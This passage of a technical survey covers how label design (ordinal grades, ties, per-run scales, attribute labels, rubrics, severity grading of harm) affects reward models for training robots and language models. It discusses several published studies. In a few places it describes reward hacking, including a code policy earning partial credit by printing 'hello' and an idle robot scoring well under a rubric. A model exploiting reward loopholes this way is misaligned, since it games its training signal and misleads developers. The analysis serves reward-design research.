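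Because the researchers simulated the labels, their assumption held by construction, but real annotators may not satisfy it. Someone who marks a response as "slightly better" is probably describing the size of a difference, not estimating how many people would agree. In Afsharrad and colleagues' tests with human grades, soft labels averaged 0.738 on RewardBench over the six combinations of dataset and language model, lower than the margin loss (0.754), the scaled loss (0.768) and the ordered logit (0.785).

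Grades that measure agreement don't distinguish severe failures from mild ones, because a clean delivery gets the top label against any failure. If grades measure the size of the difference, a clean delivery can be "slightly better" than a misplaced box and "much better" than a collision, so annotators need explicit instructions to grade that size.

### What ties add

Many annotation tasks force a choice even when the annotator sees no difference. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what this does to the learned rewards. They start from an older extension of the Bradley–Terry model:

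$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + \theta e^{r(B)}}$$

A larger $\theta$ makes ties more common, and $\theta = 1$ gives the ordinary model without ties. The model with ties is an ordered logit with three levels and thresholds at $\pm\log\theta$.

Suppose $\theta$ is 3 and the true gap is 2. Annotators would then prefer A 71% of the time, call a tie 25% of the time and prefer B 4% of the time. If they had to choose and settled ties by a coin flip, they would pick A 83% of the time. A plain Bradley–Terry model trained on those choices learns a gap of 1.61, which is 0.39 too small. The largest possible loss at this value of $\theta$ is 0.51. Small gaps shrink by a larger proportion, up to a quarter of their size. Liu, Ge and Zhu report that training with ties beat training without them, but language models supplied the ties, so the experiment doesn't show how people would use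 a tie option.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. With 25% ties, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.6% to 76.7% for one model and from 83.2% to 84.9% for the other. The models' predicted probabilities improved much more, with average loss against the simulated share of people falling from 1.04 to 0.33 for the first model and from 6.48 to 0.60 for the second. The models evidently learned from ties which reward gaps should be small, but their rankings improved little. Training on ties alone failed, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same reward.

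A tie between two clean deliveries still gets the same label as a tie between two equally bad collisions. Grading each run separately can distinguish the two cases.

### Grading one run at a time

A grade places a single run on a fixed scale, so two runs can be graded as equally bad. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels for robot tasks. A run gets 1 if nothing relevant to the goal changed, 2 for a small but insufficient change, 3 for good progress that misses major requirements, 4 if it misses a single minor requirement and 5 if it meets all of them.

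They chose this scale after a simulation test that is one of the most direct comparisons of label types. They took three manipulation tasks from the Robomimic benchmark and had the simulator label runs in three ways: pass or fail, progress from 0 to 1, and progress in five levels. For each label type, they trained a vision-language model to predict the label from a video of the whole run. They then used each of these reward models to train a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. They repeated the training with three random seeds and measured every policy by its true success rate.

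The two progress rewards worked about equally well, and nearly as well as the simulator's true reward. The learned pass/fail reward did clearly worse. The true reward was also pass/fail, so a policy could learn these tasks well without partial credit, as long as the reward was correct. The learned pass/fail reward did worse because its coarse labels trained the reward model poorly.

A plausible reason is that pass/fail labels carry little information about what matters for success. A gripper that stops a centimetre short gets the same label as one that never moves, so the reward model has to learn which detail is decisive from a limited set of videos. Progress labels show that the first gripper came closer to succeeding.

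The test doesn't entirely rule out a benefit from partial credit. The learned progress rewards might have been no more accurate than the learned pass/fail reward, and partial credit might have made up for their mistakes. To check, one could train a reward model on five levels but reward the policy only when the predicted level is 5. If that policy also did well, the explanation would be that training on five levels made the reward model more accurate.

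Lee and colleagues do show that accuracy matters. Across reward models at different stages of training, the accuracy of the predicted levels and the success of the resulting policies had a correlation of 0.83. Their tests on a real robot arm point the same way. They compared pass/fail rewards from a person with 1-to-5 rewards from two models, and ran 20 trials of each trained policy:

| Reward during training | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
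|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person, pass/fail | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B, five levels | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, five levels | 10% | 45% |

The coarsest reward performed best because a person supplied it and was presumably almost always right. Training for each task lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts per task. That is feasible for opening one drawer but not for thousands of tasks.

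Graded labels for such a model can take little work to produce. Most robot datasets contain almost only successes, so Lee and colleagues made failures from them. They used a language model to change the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short to show partial progress. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model on the benchmark rose from 0.845 levels to 1.450. But neither method produces examples of a robot dropping something or hitting someone, so the model has to learn about such failures from a separate set of real runs, which all come from a single type of robot.

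### Learning rewards from ratings

A developer who has only ratings must turn them into a reward for each action. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents R4, a method that uses only the order of the ratings. R4 picks one run from each rating level, adds up the rewards that the model predicts along each run, ranks the runs by these totals, and compares the ranks with the ratings. If three runs have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is the mean squared difference, $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67$. Because exact ranks change in jumps, they provide no gradient for training, so R4 uses a smooth approximation.

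An earlier method sets boundaries between the levels and pulls the total reward of every run towards the middle of its level. This pull can rule out the rater's real preferences, because two runs with the same rating may not be equally good. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, when ratings are consistent and ranks are exact, R4 accepts every reward function that puts the levels in the right order and rejects all others.

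This guarantee is also a weakness when severity matters. R4 uses only the order of the levels, as error-free comparisons do, so a reward function can fit the labels equally well whether it penalizes a collision 25 times as much as a misplaced box or only slightly more.

On simulated robots, R4 learned faster or reached higher returns than the earlier rating method on all three tasks that used a fixed set of ratings. When ratings arrived during training, it learned faster than every other method on three of six tasks and reached higher final returns on four. The other methods included some that learn from comparisons, which received as many comparisons as R4 received ratings. Each comparison involves two runs, so R4 required half as much viewing as those methods.

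### Partial credit for broken programs

Ordinal labels are convenient for code because the computer can assign them. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gave a program +1 for passing all its tests, −0.3 for failing any test, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1 for failing to compile. These rewards rank failures by how far the program got.

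A wrong answer can be worse than a crash, though. If a payroll program crashes, somebody notices on payday, but one that deducts too much tax may run for months before anyone checks. The second program is closer to working, which makes it a better starting point for learning, but it may do far more damage in use. A developer who wants severity labels would have to label it as the worse failure.

Sijwali and Saha (2026) use a similar ladder in *SecureCodeRL*. About 60% of the failures they examined were wrong outputs, 25% were programs that printed nothing, and only about 5% were crashes. They therefore award 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything. Passing tests earns the remaining 0.4 in proportion to the number passed. A program that always prints "hello" would earn 0.6, so a policy could collect more than half the reward without attempting the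 problem.

The study offers very little evidence that the ladder helps. After training, the best policy wrote valid syntax for 60% of 20 problems, up from 45%, and passed at least one test on only one problem. Two other policies trained with reinforcement learning wrote valid syntax less often than the starting model. The study also didn't compare the ladder with a pass/fail reward, so it can't show whether partial credit caused the improvement.

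The spacing between reward levels may also matter less than it seems. Suppose three of four programs in a GRPO group don't compile and the fourth runs but fails a test. With Shojaee and colleagues' numbers, the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and −0.3, and the fourth program gets an advantage of +1.73. If it had passed every test, its advantage would also have been +1.73. When a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference between them. Shojaee and colleagues trained with a value function instead, which avoids this problem.

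### Scales for harm

The ladders for robots and code both measure distance from success. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, graded harm itself. Their dataset contains 265,000 pairs of questions and answers from language models, with labels from people and an AI system working together. Each unsafe pair gets one of three levels:

- **Minor** harm has short-lived effects on individuals, who recover without outside help.
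- **Moderate** harm usually involves breaking the law. It may hurt individuals severely or affect groups to a limited extent, and it calls for professionals or the government to step in.
- **Severe** harm often targets groups. It is widespread and long-lasting, and recovery takes national or international resources.

These definitions combine how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, and what response it requires. On a plain reading, a robot that breaks a worker's leg and a robot that kills a worker both cause moderate harm, because each severely hurts one individual, so a warehouse would need its own scale.

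Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels. It caught 94% of unsafe pairs when the task was only to separate safe from unsafe. When the task was to identify the severity level, it recognised 47% of the minor cases, 85% of the moderate ones and 64% of the severe ones. A system that relied on it to escalate severe cases would miss more than a third of them.

The policy also never learned from the severity levels. People had distinguished three levels of harm in the data, but for training, Ji and colleagues used comparisons of which answer was more harmful and a label that marked each answer as harmful or harmless. All three levels therefore had the same harmful label in the reward the policy learned from.

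*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which the reward depends on how severe a violation is. One reward model scores an answer's helpfulness, $h$, and another scores its safety, $s$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is $h \times s$. A fully compliant answer gets $s = 1$, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline violation of low severity gets something in between.

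Suppose a user asks for something risky. An answer with a minor violation might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, which multiply to a reward of 0.45. A polite refusal that suggests a safer alternative might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.60. The refusal gets the higher reward as long as its helpfulness stays above 0.45. With a pass/fail safety score that counted the violation as unsafe, the first answer would get a reward of 0, and even a fairly useless refusal would get more. Grading severity can therefore favor a more helpful answer despite a minor violation, which a developer may or may not want.

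At the other end, the scale stops at zero. An answer that helps with a burglary and one that helps with a mass poisoning both score 0 if both are definite violations, and so does a perfectly safe but useless answer. Multiplying by $s$ separates minor violations from serious ones but does not distinguish among the serious ones.

Yuan and colleagues compared this method with training to refuse, on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. In a controlled experiment, the new method made answers safer on requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. They also report that the remaining violations were less severe. However, besides grading severity, the new method taught the model to give partial answers instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal, and that change alone could make violations milder.

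### When levels become numbers

An ordinal scale fixes the order of its levels but not the distances between them. Training needs distances, and the simplest choice is to use the level number as the reward. That makes the step from 1 to 2 as valuable as the step from 4 to 5.

Suppose a scale gives a clean delivery in the warehouse 5 points, a misplaced box 4 and a collision 1. A policy that misplaces 10% of its boxes loses an average of 0.10 points per run, and one that has collisions in 8% of runs loses 0.32. The first policy correctly scores higher, which it did not with pass/fail labels. If the second policy had collisions in only 1% of runs, it would still cause 0.5 units of harm per run, at 50 units per collision, compared with 0.2 for the first. But it would lose only 0.04 points, so it would score higher. The scale ranks the wrong policy first whenever the second policy's collision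 rate is between 0.4% and 2.5%.

The remedy is to treat the levels as names and assign a reward to each one separately. A developer could assign −2 to the level for a misplaced box and −50 to the level for a collision, while annotators still choose from five levels. Someone still has to choose the rewards, and a level that covers both bruises and deaths gives both the same reward.

Spacing the levels evenly also distorts the evaluation of reward models. Lee and colleagues rank the models by the average distance between predicted and true levels, so scoring a near success as 5 instead of 4 counts the same as scoring a run as 2 instead of 1. The first mistake rewards a failure as a success, while the second makes little difference to a policy that can already do better than level 2.

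### When people grade differently

In a study by Kharyal and colleagues, eight people rated runs of simulated robots and each chose how many rating levels to use, with choices ranging from 4 to 12. Some put only one run in certain levels, and people often gave different ratings to runs that had earned similar rewards in the simulator. R4 still beat the earlier rating method, and the participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 out of 7.

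The study doesn't show that R4 can handle disagreement between people, because each reward model learned from one person's ratings. Pooling ratings would be harder, since a 3 may be the top rating from someone who uses four levels but is a poor one from someone who uses twelve. A fixed scale with a description of each level should help, but people can apply the same description more or less strictly. An ordered logit could in principle learn separate thresholds for each annotator, which would correct for differences in strictness but not for differences of opinion.

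Averaging hides such differences. If half the annotators give the drive through the closed area a 5 because nothing happened, and half give it a 1 because it broke a rule, the mean is 3, even though none of them thought the drive was mediocre. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a probability for every rating instead of a single score, so it can represent ratings split between the two ends of the scale. The model learns mainly from comparisons, by raising the probability that a rating drawn for the winner exceeds one drawn for the loser.

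Comparisons alone don't establish where good ends and bad begins, so the researchers also labeled some responses good, normal or bad. Training then concentrates each labeled response's probability in the matching part of the rating scale, so two bad responses can both receive low ratings even though one beat the other. The labels raised average accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three benchmarks. The gain is small, but these benchmarks mostly test which response is better, while the labels are meant to show whether either is acceptable.

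### Different failures on one line

Adding more levels to a label doesn't help when two runs differ in more than one way. Suppose annotators grade warehouse runs from 1 to 5 for overall quality. A robot that carries its box safely but stops halfway might get a 3. A robot that delivers on time but nearly hits a worker might also get a 3, as a compromise between its good timing and its dangerous driving. The two robots get the same reward, even though the first needs to keep going and the second needs to give people more room.

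Grades are clearer when a scale measures only one quality, but the scale then ignores the others. The near accident would score 5 under RoboReward's rubric if the instruction mentioned only the box, and the halfway stop would get full marks on a scale for harm. Adding more levels to either scale would not fix this.

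## What kind of failure it is: labels with several attributes

An attribute label records one quality or one kind of error, and a run can have several. The robot that stops halfway might get 2 out of 5 for progress and 5 for safety, while the near accident might get 5 for progress and 1 for safety. These labels distinguish the two runs, which both had an overall score of 3.

### Three kinds of error in one answer

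Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, ran the first direct test of such labels against overall preferences. They call their method Fine-Grained RLHF, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The policy had to answer factual questions in a few sentences, using Wikipedia passages. It started as a small language model that had learned from 1,000 human-written answers. Workers then read one of its answers to each of about 2,850 further questions and marked three kinds of error:

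| Kind of error | Text that one label covers | What the reward model learns from | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | "Error" or "no error" | 0.3 |
| False or unsupported by the passages | One sentence | "Error" or "no error" | 0.5 |
| Incomplete | The whole answer | Pairs in which the more complete answer wins | 0.3 |

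Each kind has its own reward model. The relevance and fact models give +1 to a piece of text without an error and −1 to a piece with one, and the completeness model gives the whole answer a score. The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to the $j$-th piece of answer $y$ to question $x$, and $w_k$ is that model's weight. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at $T_j^k$, the last token of the piece, and 0 elsewhere, so the policy receives each score as soon as it finishes that piece. The last term penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model by comparing how likely each is to write token $a_t$ after the text so far, $s_t$.

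In the paper's example, someone asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The policy answers that it takes longer, which is false, and adds that water boils at a lower temperature there, which is true. The first sentence scores 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for facts. The second scores 0.3 and 0.5, and the whole answer scores 0.3 for completeness. The total is 0.9 even though the policy got the question wrong. A true first sentence would have raised the total to 1.9, so training still favours the right answer, and the penalty applies to the sentence with the mistake. A reward model for overall preferences gives the same answer a single score of −0.35 after the last word.

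Wu and colleagues trained one policy on overall preferences and another on the three separate rewards. In the results below, relevance and facts are each the share of text pieces with no predicted error, and completeness is the completeness model's average score.

| Policy | Relevance | Facts | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| Trained on overall preferences | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
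| Trained on separate rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

Training on overall preferences reduced false statements but made relevance worse than before training. Separate rewards improved factual accuracy and completeness more, without reducing relevance. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) describes a mechanism that could explain the drop in relevance. If the winner of a comparison is better overall but worse on one quality, training on that comparison pushes the policy to get worse on that quality. For example, a worker may well prefer a correct but rambling answer to a concise but false one, and the policy then learns to ramble.

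These scores come from the same three reward models that trained the policy with separate rewards, which gives it an unfair advantage. But people found the same pattern when they checked 200 test questions. They judged its answers more complete than the preference-trained policy's in 39 cases and less complete in 19, with the rest tied. Overall quality was much closer, with people preferring the policy with separate rewards in 61 cases and the preference-trained one in 49. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. Still, the preference-trained policy had learned from exactly this kind of judgement, so even a draw would be a respectable result for the policy with separate rewards.

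The completeness model ranked pairs correctly 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the overall-preference model. But each model was tested on its own labels. People chose the winners for the preference model, while a program chose them for the completeness model by checking which answer drew on more of the passage sentences used in a worker's corrected version. A program applies its rule consistently, which makes its choices easier to predict, so some of the 13.7-point gap may reflect consistent labels rather than a clearer question.

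### Was it the kind or the place?

The separate rewards gave the policy the kind of each error and its place in the answer, while the preference reward gave neither. The comparison changed both at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from information about the kind of error alone.

Knowing where an error occurs can help a great deal even when there is only one kind of error. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a model to write less toxic text. Toxicity was the only error, and the same program scored it throughout. Average toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 when the program scored the whole text at the end, and to 0.081 when it scored the change after each sentence.

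The best evidence for labeling the kind of failure comes from switching reward models off. The figures here come from a different set of questions, so they don't exactly match the earlier figures.

| Reward models in use | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance model | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| No fact model | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
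| No completeness model | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied large parts of the passages into its answers. Without the fact model, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up. The last row best separates the effect of identifying the kind of error from the effect of locating it. Removing the completeness model cut completeness by more than half, and that drop can't come from losing the location of errors, because this model scores the whole answer once, at the end, just as a preference model does.

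Changing the weights also changed the policy. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4, the relevance score on the test questions rose from 0.513 to 0.637, but the scores for facts and completeness fell, from 0.816 to 0.760 and from 0.139 to −0.231. Lowering the weight to 0.2 had the opposite effects. Relevance and completeness compete because background information makes an answer more complete but less relevant by a strict standard. A developer with only an overall preference score can't adjust this balance without collecting new preferences.

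Training two more policies would have separated the effect of distinguishing kinds of error from the effect of giving feedback on each sentence. One would receive all three kinds of reward only at the end of the answer, and the other would receive a plain "error" or "no error" after each sentence, whatever the error. Later work on checklists comes close to the first, because a checklist usually covers a whole answer.

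### Scores for several qualities

The most common attribute labels are ratings of a whole answer on several scales. *HelpSteer* (2023) presented a dataset of answers rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), collected 21,362 answers with the same five ratings, each from 0 to 4. Its reward model has one output for each attribute, and training minimises the squared difference between each output and its rating. If annotators gave an answer 1 for correctness and the model predicts 3, that attribute adds 4 to the loss, however well the model predicts the other four.

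Wang and colleagues argue that training a reward model to predict verbosity as a separate attribute helps it distinguish length from quality. Longer answers tend to be more helpful, so a model trained only on which answer was preferred may learn to reward length, a familiar weakness of reward models.

The attributes alone didn't guarantee a good reward model. The same 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 66.1% on RewardBench after training on the first HelpSteer and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2, which has the same five attributes. HelpSteer2 has answers from stronger models and at least three annotators per answer instead of one, and it keeps only about half of the annotations collected.

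Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs, usually called heads. The labels came from eight datasets, and no answer had labels for all 19 heads. Training skipped the missing labels, so an answer with only a safety label affected only the safety head. A small extra network then weighted the heads according to the prompt.

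ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the plain Bradley–Terry model it was built from. But its extra network learned from ten sets of preference pairs, so the gain can't be credited to the attribute ratings alone.

Five of the model's 19 heads concern code, several measure overall quality in slightly different ways, and two measure helpfulness because two datasets rated it under different instructions. Only one head is specifically about safety, and its labels are just "safe" or "unsafe", so a model with 19 attributes can still put every dangerous answer under one bad label.

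### Many yes/no questions

An attribute label doesn't need a scale. Several binary questions about the same run can keep apart outcomes that a single binary question merges. Five questions are enough for the warehouse:

| Outcome | Right slot? | On time? | Kept its distance? | Hit nobody? | Stayed out of closed areas? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean delivery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slow delivery | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
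| Near success | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Near accident | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Collision | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Closed-area drive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every row is different. Each answer is as coarse as the rack camera's label, but five of them allow up to 32 combinations.

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes a method of this type that the company has used since GPT-4. A fixed language model checks simple features of an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology, judges the user or complies with the request. Rules then use the results to sort answers into three classes. When a request calls for a firm refusal, the ideal answer apologises briefly and declines without judging the user. A refusal that lectures the user instead of apologising is less good, and complying is unacceptable.

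OpenAI turns the statements into a reward with a linear model, whose weights it fits on a small set of example answers. It adds this reward to the score from a reward model for helpfulness. OpenAI reports that the resulting models were about as safe as those trained on human safety labels and refused fewer harmless requests. When the safety policy changes, OpenAI can edit the rules instead of collecting new labels. It also says the method suits clear rules better than subjective tasks such as writing a good essay.

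Rubrics extend the idea by giving each prompt its own list of questions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula that handles both wanted and unwanted properties. Let $g_k$ be 1 if criterion $k$ holds and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_k$ be its weight, which is negative for an unwanted property. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

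A run therefore earns credit for each wanted property it has and each unwanted one it avoids. Suppose the warehouse weights are 5 for the right slot, 2 for being on time, −3 for driving too close to someone, −10 for hitting someone and −2 for entering a closed area. The collision gets an appropriately low score of 2/22, or 0.09. But a robot that never leaves its charging station avoids all three faults and scores 15/22, or 0.68.

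### Checklists against one overall score

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested rubrics as training rewards for questions in medicine and science. Language models wrote the rubrics, usually with access to a reference answer, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or pitfall. A judge model scored the policy's answers in one of several ways, and the team used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on the scores.

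In one version, the judge assessed each criterion separately, and the results were combined in a weighted sum. In another, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating gave the best results overall. Compared with a 1-to-10 rating from a judge without a rubric, it improved scores by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

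The HealthBench figure probably overstates how much rubrics help, because HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, and the same judge model produced both the training rewards and the test scores. The multiple-choice gain doesn't have this problem, but it is smaller.

A further experiment separates two sources of the benefit. These are HealthBench scores for policies that all learned from a single 1-to-10 rating:

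| What the judge had | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric written without outside help added 8.1 points, about as much as showing the judge a good answer. Turning the good answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points. The judge rated the whole answer in every case, so the location of the errors can't explain these gains. They are therefore better evidence for the value of naming kinds of error than the overall result in Fine-Grained RLHF. They also show that naming the kinds can help even if the policy never receives separate labels. The rubric seems to help mainly by telling the judge what to look for. When Gunjal and colleagues compared judges' choices with human preferences,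 smaller judges gained the most from it.

A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer was concise and correct, did worse than rubrics specific to each question because it missed common mistakes. Removing all the pitfall criteria from the specific rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing a useful pitfall requires foreseeing a model's most common or most serious mistakes, which language models did poorly.

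In one of their examples, a patient's blood is dangerously acidic, and the standard formula gives a bicarbonate dose of 780 units. The reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting too quickly can cause complications. Under the weighted-sum version's weights, a hypothetical answer that does the arithmetic correctly but recommends all 780 could earn 2.4 of 5.3 points, or 0.45, for the formula, the working and the patient's details. An answer that recommends the right dose with no explanation earns 1.9 points, or 0.36. The rubric records the dangerous dose as a separate error, but points for correct arithmetic can offset it in the sum. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that policy training treats two sets of scores the same if their weighted sums are equal.

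### Do separate labels give separate judgements?

Rating five attributes separately doesn't guarantee that the ratings are independent. In HelpSteer2, the ratings for correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943, so either one predicts about 89% of the variation in the other. This may be accurate, since a wrong answer is seldom helpful, or annotators may have based both ratings on one general impression. Neither the ratings alone nor a reward model that has learned to predict them can show which explanation is right. Answers that are correct but useless, or helpful despite a mistake, would make a better test.

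ArmoRM has a similar problem with length. Its developers found that most of the 19 heads were highly correlated with the verbosity head. They corrected each head by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ was chosen to make the corrected score uncorrelated with verbosity on one reference dataset. This doesn't remove correlations among the other heads, and the correlation with verbosity may return on different data.

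ArmoRM's training may also limit how separate its heads can be. Its developers took the body from a reward model trained on overall preferences and froze it before adding the heads. Each head is a weighted sum of features that the body computes. If preference training had discarded the difference between a rude answer and a dangerous one, a new head couldn't recover it.

*reward-lens* (2026) offers some evidence that the design still makes a difference inside the network. It tracked the layer where the score gap between a better and a worse answer reaches half its final size. In a single-score model of the same size, the gap reached that point about 90% of the way through the network for every quality tested. In ArmoRM, it did so earlier on average, and the layer varied much more from pair to pair. The two models were also trained on different data, so the heads may not be the cause. The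 difference in timing also doesn't show that the safety head measures safety.

A more direct approach is to check what information a reward model holds. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) froze existing reward models and trained a simple classifier on each one's final internal representation to predict harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes. It reports that no model ranked high on all six. For one of the best models, the classifier sorted answers into three levels of harm with 87.3% accuracy but into three levels of correctness with only 51.5%, and no model in the main comparison did better on correctness. Guessing among three equally common levels would give 33%.

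Some of the easier two-way results need caution. Five quite different models, from 2 to 8 billion parameters, all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, as would be expected if the classifier had learned to always give the most common answer. The ratings are also correlated, so a classifier for correctness can do fairly well by detecting general quality. Even the three-way harm test merges the two most serious of the four original levels, so it can't show whether a reward model separates moderate from severe harm.

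Huo and colleagues also trained policies with ten reward models and found that a reward model's accuracy on each attribute predicted how well the policy did on that attribute, with correlations above 0.8. But the reward models differed mainly in how much preference data they were trained on, from 50,000 to 400,000 examples, and in the size of the underlying language model. More data and a larger model probably improve every attribute together, so these correlations don't show that each attribute has its own effect.

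Attribute labels can be useful even when the judgements overlap. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network with two outputs: a single overall score learned from preference pairs, and a set of attribute scores learned from HelpSteer2. They then used this joint model to train policies and to pick the best of many answers, on prompts unlike those in the joint model's training data. A larger reward model judged the results in place of people. The joint model beat all the alternatives. It did about as well with the overall score alone as with the attribute scores averaged in, so the attribute labels had improved the representation that both outputs share.

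Training the attribute model separately was riskier. When Zhang and colleagues did this and averaged its scores with those of a preference model, the combination was worse at picking answers than the preference model alone. High-quality attribute ratings are scarce, so the attribute model was weak and made the combined scores worse.

According to the paper's theory, a high overall score in the joint model guarantees, under certain conditions, a reasonably high average across attributes. That guarantee doesn't rule out a severe failure on one attribute, because an answer that scores 5 on four attributes and 1 on safety still averages 4.2.

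### What the labels cost

Wu and colleagues found that workers took about 6 minutes per question, at a cost of about $1.65, whether they gave preferences or marked errors. For preferences, they compared four answers in all six possible pairs. For error labels, they marked the errors in one answer and wrote a corrected version, so these finer labels cost four times as much per answer.

The minutes spent marking one answer give a reward model many labels to learn from. Fewer than 3,000 answers produced about 15,400 labelled sentence parts for the relevance model and 5,000 labelled sentences for the fact model. The same number of questions produced about 15,000 preference pairs.

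Workers also agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better. When two people checked the same 300 answers, they agreed on relevance for 83% of sentence parts, on factual accuracy for 92% of sentences and on completeness for 85% of answers, though they often disagreed about where an error began and ended. These figures include agreement by chance. About 75% of answers were incomplete, so two people who randomly marked 75% of answers incomplete would agree 62.5% of the time.

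HelpSteer2 shows that a narrower question doesn't always produce more agreement. It measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
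| After clearer guidelines and checks | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Helpfulness, the broadest of the five attributes, had nearly the highest agreement from the start. Coherence had the lowest, partly because nearly every answer was coherent (the average rating was 3.64 out of 4), which left little variation to agree about. An annotator can check a false sentence against a passage, but has no similar reference for checking whether an answer deserves a 3 for complexity. So agreement probably depends more on whether the annotator can look up the answer than on how narrow the question is.

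The final filter removed answers whose annotators disagreed strongly about helpfulness, so the filter itself partly explains the last rise for helpfulness. The filter also leaves unreliable ratings for other attributes in place. *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (2026) found that training examples with suspect labels for one quality of a video often had good labels for another, and that a total across qualities hid this. A developer who filters each attribute separately can keep an answer's good ratings and drop only the bad ones.

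### Rare kinds of failure

Every new category divides the same data into smaller groups. If a developer labels 20,000 warehouse runs and one in a thousand is dangerous, there are 20 dangerous runs. Dividing them equally into collisions, near accidents, falling loads and blocked exits leaves five of each. Even 20 runs are too few to test a reward model precisely. If it catches 16 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

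Agreement figures don't help here either. If two annotators each independently miss half of the dangerous runs, they will disagree on about 10 runs out of 20,000 and agree on the other 99.95%.

Even Fine-Grained RLHF merged some failures that its annotators had kept apart. Workers chose among five types of faulty text. Only about 1% of the errors they marked were incoherent, and Wu and colleagues grouped incoherence with irrelevance and repetition. They also combined false statements with unsupported ones. Workers had recorded whether an incomplete response lacked the answer itself, important background or minor background, but the completeness model didn't use that distinction.

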